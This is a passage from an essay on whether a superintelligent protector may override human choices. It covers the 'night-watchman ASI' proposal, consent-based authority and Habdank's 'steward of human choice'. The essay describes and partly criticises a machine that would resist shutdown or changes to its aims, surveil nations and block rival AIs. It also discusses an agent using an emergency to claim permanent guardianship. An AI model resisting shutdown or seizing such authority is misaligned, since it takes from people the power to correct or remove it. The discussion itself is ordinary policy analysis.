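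A reader replies that people do need the Minds to protect them from anyone who wants power or military glory, because such people have repeatedly caused human civilisations to collapse. This is a serious argument, but it justifies much less reliance on Minds than the Culture has. A society could use a Mind to stop conquerors and still run its own hospitals, argue about its own taxes and raise its own children.

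Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, fears that people would hand over the rest of their decisions too. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence that sincerely acts in humanity's best interests and eventually places all of humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement by which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't. Nobody has to force people into it, because once the machine makes better decisions than they do, choosing for themselves seems illogical. As people choose less, they lose the skill of choosing, which makes the guardian harder to remove. Krook compares them to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders described, and argues that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy.

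That last claim is too strong to guide an outside agent. Extinction destroys autonomy completely, so the value of autonomy can't justify letting a people die rather than managing them for a time. It can also be reasonable to choose for oneself and do worse, as when people knowingly cook a mediocre dinner though a better restaurant is open next door. But the worry about lost skills is sound, because it applies even to a protector that would gladly leave. If nobody on the planet has negotiated a treaty for two hundred years, the protector's departure could be very dangerous.

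### The night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) makes a more modest proposal for what people should do if they learn how to make an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, that reliably does what it should. Even then, its author expects the period around the first such machine to be frightening. Small groups might use powerful AI to release a virus, and a country might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy get too far ahead. The paper therefore proposes that the leading powers, such as the United States and China, jointly build an ASI with the narrow job of keeping the peace.

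The name comes from philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. The machine would do this among nations. It would prevent invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would first tell Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead, the machine would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

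Its other duties follow partly from that one. It would watch the world closely enough to detect an attack, but as unobtrusively as possible. A rival superintelligence could defeat it, so it would either prevent others from training one or inspect the new system to make sure it posed no threat. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit stronger AI systems over time, perhaps paying for this by taking part in the economy. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by a procedure the powers had agreed in advance.

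The author also gives it some less obvious tasks: preventing anyone from permanently entrenching a government with AI, stopping countries from extorting concessions from one another, and blocking early claims to outer space. Suppose that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. The author thinks this treaty would have no legitimacy today, because those powers didn't speak for later people and had no idea what they were giving away.

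The proposal depends on a treaty. The powers would first write down the machine's duties and then watch its construction closely enough to be confident that nobody had slipped in a secret instruction. They would have to compromise, perhaps even by exempting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the author would regret. The American states made comparable bargains over slavery and representation because they all preferred some union to none. When the wording was unclear, a panel of people or AI systems could interpret it, or the machine could predict what a particular panel would decide. Amending the machine's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The treaty shouldn't name those powers, since the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years.

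All this is proposed as a transition. Countries could later form a world government if they did so without coercion, and people would leave the large questions about the future until they were wiser and safer. If the powers couldn't trust a single machine, they could build two that oversaw different parts of the world, or divide the work so that one system proposed an action, another checked that the treaty allowed it, and a third carried it out.

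One good objection from a reader is that war is now the last resort behind every negotiation. If nobody can fight, somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the parties fail to agree, and the outcome of a dispute depends on that decision. On Earth the rule might be that everyone keeps what they have, but that doesn't settle who gets unclaimed planets. The objection also matters to peoples without a state. The Hungarians in Mill's example could not have fought for independence if a machine had been protecting every existing border, and their rulers would have had less reason to bargain with them.

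Others doubted that anyone could define peace precisely enough. For example, China might send police to Taiwan to arrest people, rather than soldiers to conquer it. Or a state might begin to massacre a minority, and the minority might try to secede. The machine would have to decide whose violence to stop, which is hard without judging who is in the right. The duty to prevent "underhanded" bargaining is vaguer still, since most bargaining involves some pressure.

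Readers also asked who would oversee the watchman. One thought that a global monopoly on force, with surveillance to match, came alarmingly close to global dictatorship. Another suggested using AI inspectors that would search only for weapons such as engineered viruses and then have everything else wiped from their memory. Someone replied that people would have no reason by default to believe the inspectors worked this way, and that later officials would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes. Several readers questioned whether anyone could make such a powerful machine reliable. One warned that the first country able to build a watchman might launch its own without consulting anyone.

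The proposal is best when it is limited to acts such as disabling an invading army's weapons, which nearly all the people under attack would welcome. Once the machine also judges negotiations, forms of government and claims to the stars, it does much of the work of an unelected world government.

I would also be less relaxed than the author about retirement.

 

If eight major powers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to retire a machine that had outlived its purpose, and decided independently, all eight would agree only about one time in six. Any power that benefited from the existing borders could keep the machine in place for ever by refusing to agree. The treaty could instead have the machine's authority lapse every twenty years unless all the powers renewed it. A country planning a war could then refuse to renew, but the others would have plenty of warning.

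### Permission given in advance

The watchman's builders want the countries it will restrain to agree to it first. In Pettit's example of why this matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads at midnight and Bob refuses, he is following her instructions, so his power over her isn't arbitrary. If Bob had instead taken the keys while she was out because he thought she drank too much, she would be subject to his will, even if he refused her in the same words.

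Andrea gave Bob the keys and can have them back tomorrow. A protector needs similar permission, given by the people it protects and open to withdrawal. If the planet's peoples authorised the agent in a calm year to destroy missiles in flight, and could withdraw permission on a year's notice, it would be carrying out their decision even when it destroyed missiles launched by a panicking president. The notice period would prevent a government from dismissing the agent and launching missiles the next day. The people would also need to renew the permission from time to time, because later generations will not have given it.

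The night watchman doesn't quite fit this model. The machine would restrain every country, but only the major powers would have to agree to amend the treaty. Small countries might be glad of the protection, since they are the most likely to be invaded, but they would have no say in the rules they lived under or in later changes to them.

Defence against attack doesn't require permission from the whole planet, which seems impossible to get. Each country can authorise the agent to protect its own people. If one country, West, signs and another, East, doesn't, the agent may destroy East's missiles on their way to West, because East never had a right to land them there. But a few willing countries can't authorise limits on fishing and burning fuel for the rest, because those limits restrain everyone's daily life.

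An agent that asks for permission must also accept a refusal. People may say yes to a being that could destroy them because they are afraid to say no. Refusing would be easier if the agent had already accepted a few refusals on smaller matters and had explained beforehand what it would do if people refused.

Sometimes there is no time to ask permission. If missiles are already in the air after a false alarm, an agent has about as much justification for stopping them unasked as a passer-by has for pulling a drowning child from a pond. What it does afterwards shows whether it has appointed itself as a guardian. It could release its evidence, answer questions, ask whether people want the same help in future, and leave if they don't. If it announced that the near miss proved they needed a permanent guardian, it would be using one emergency to acquire a power that nobody had offered it.

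### The steward of human choice

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes making AI safe by training it on a worldview in which our universe is a simulation, its creator runs it for the sake of what free human lives produce, and the AI exists only as long as the simulation does. An AI that held this view should become a "steward of human choice". Even when it doesn't know, or doesn't like, what people have chosen, it serves their choices, never substitutes its own, and never uses its power to support one person's choice against another's.

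Habdank applies this to three situations. If a competent, informed person refuses help, the AI doesn't override the refusal, even to save the person's life, though it may keep offering. If nobody can know what the person would choose, because they are unconscious, in shock or too young, the AI helps, since they can still refuse help later, whereas death would end their ability to choose. If one person wants to harm another, the AI may protect the victim, because the respect it owes people doesn't extend to choices to coerce or harm others.

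The steward also accepts legitimate human decisions about itself, including being shut down, and normally accepts those whose legitimacy is unclear. It may object openly but must not use deception, sabotage or self-copying to avoid the result. Habdank thinks an AI's belief that humanity can't do without it is the belief most likely to be self-serving. Any long-serving protector should probably be suspicious of the same belief in itself.

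Leading AI companies have published principles on similar points. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which Habdank discusses, is meant to shape the character and values of its Claude models rather than just give them rules. Anthropic asks the models to respect people's choices about their own lives, including choices the models would not make, and not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, although they may disagree openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, lists human agency among its five main values and directs models to serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Both documents describe helpers that others can correct, whereas nobody can correct an outside agent unless it agrees to be corrected.

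Habdank's rule is fairly clear for the false alarm and the imposed war. The people under the missiles haven't refused help, and stopping the missiles protects them from others. Slow ruin is harder because the steward isn't allowed to justify interference by a speculative distant benefit, so it seems limited to advice for most of the two centuries. Yet the damage becomes less speculative every decade, and a child who goes hungry because of somebody else's fishing is in a sense a victim. Habdank distinguishes harm the AI can see from remote consequences it can only guess at, but doesn't specify when a remote consequence becomes visible harm.

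On the childless planet, the agent must respect an informed refusal under the rule, and that surely includes a refusal to have children. But an AI that held the worldview behind the rule would believe its own existence depended on humanity's, which would give it a powerful motive to find some fault in the decision, perhaps by calling it uninformed. Habdank makes respect for human choice the overriding constraint, so the AI should respect the decision despite that motive. Nobody has yet trained a model on this worldview to find out whether it would.
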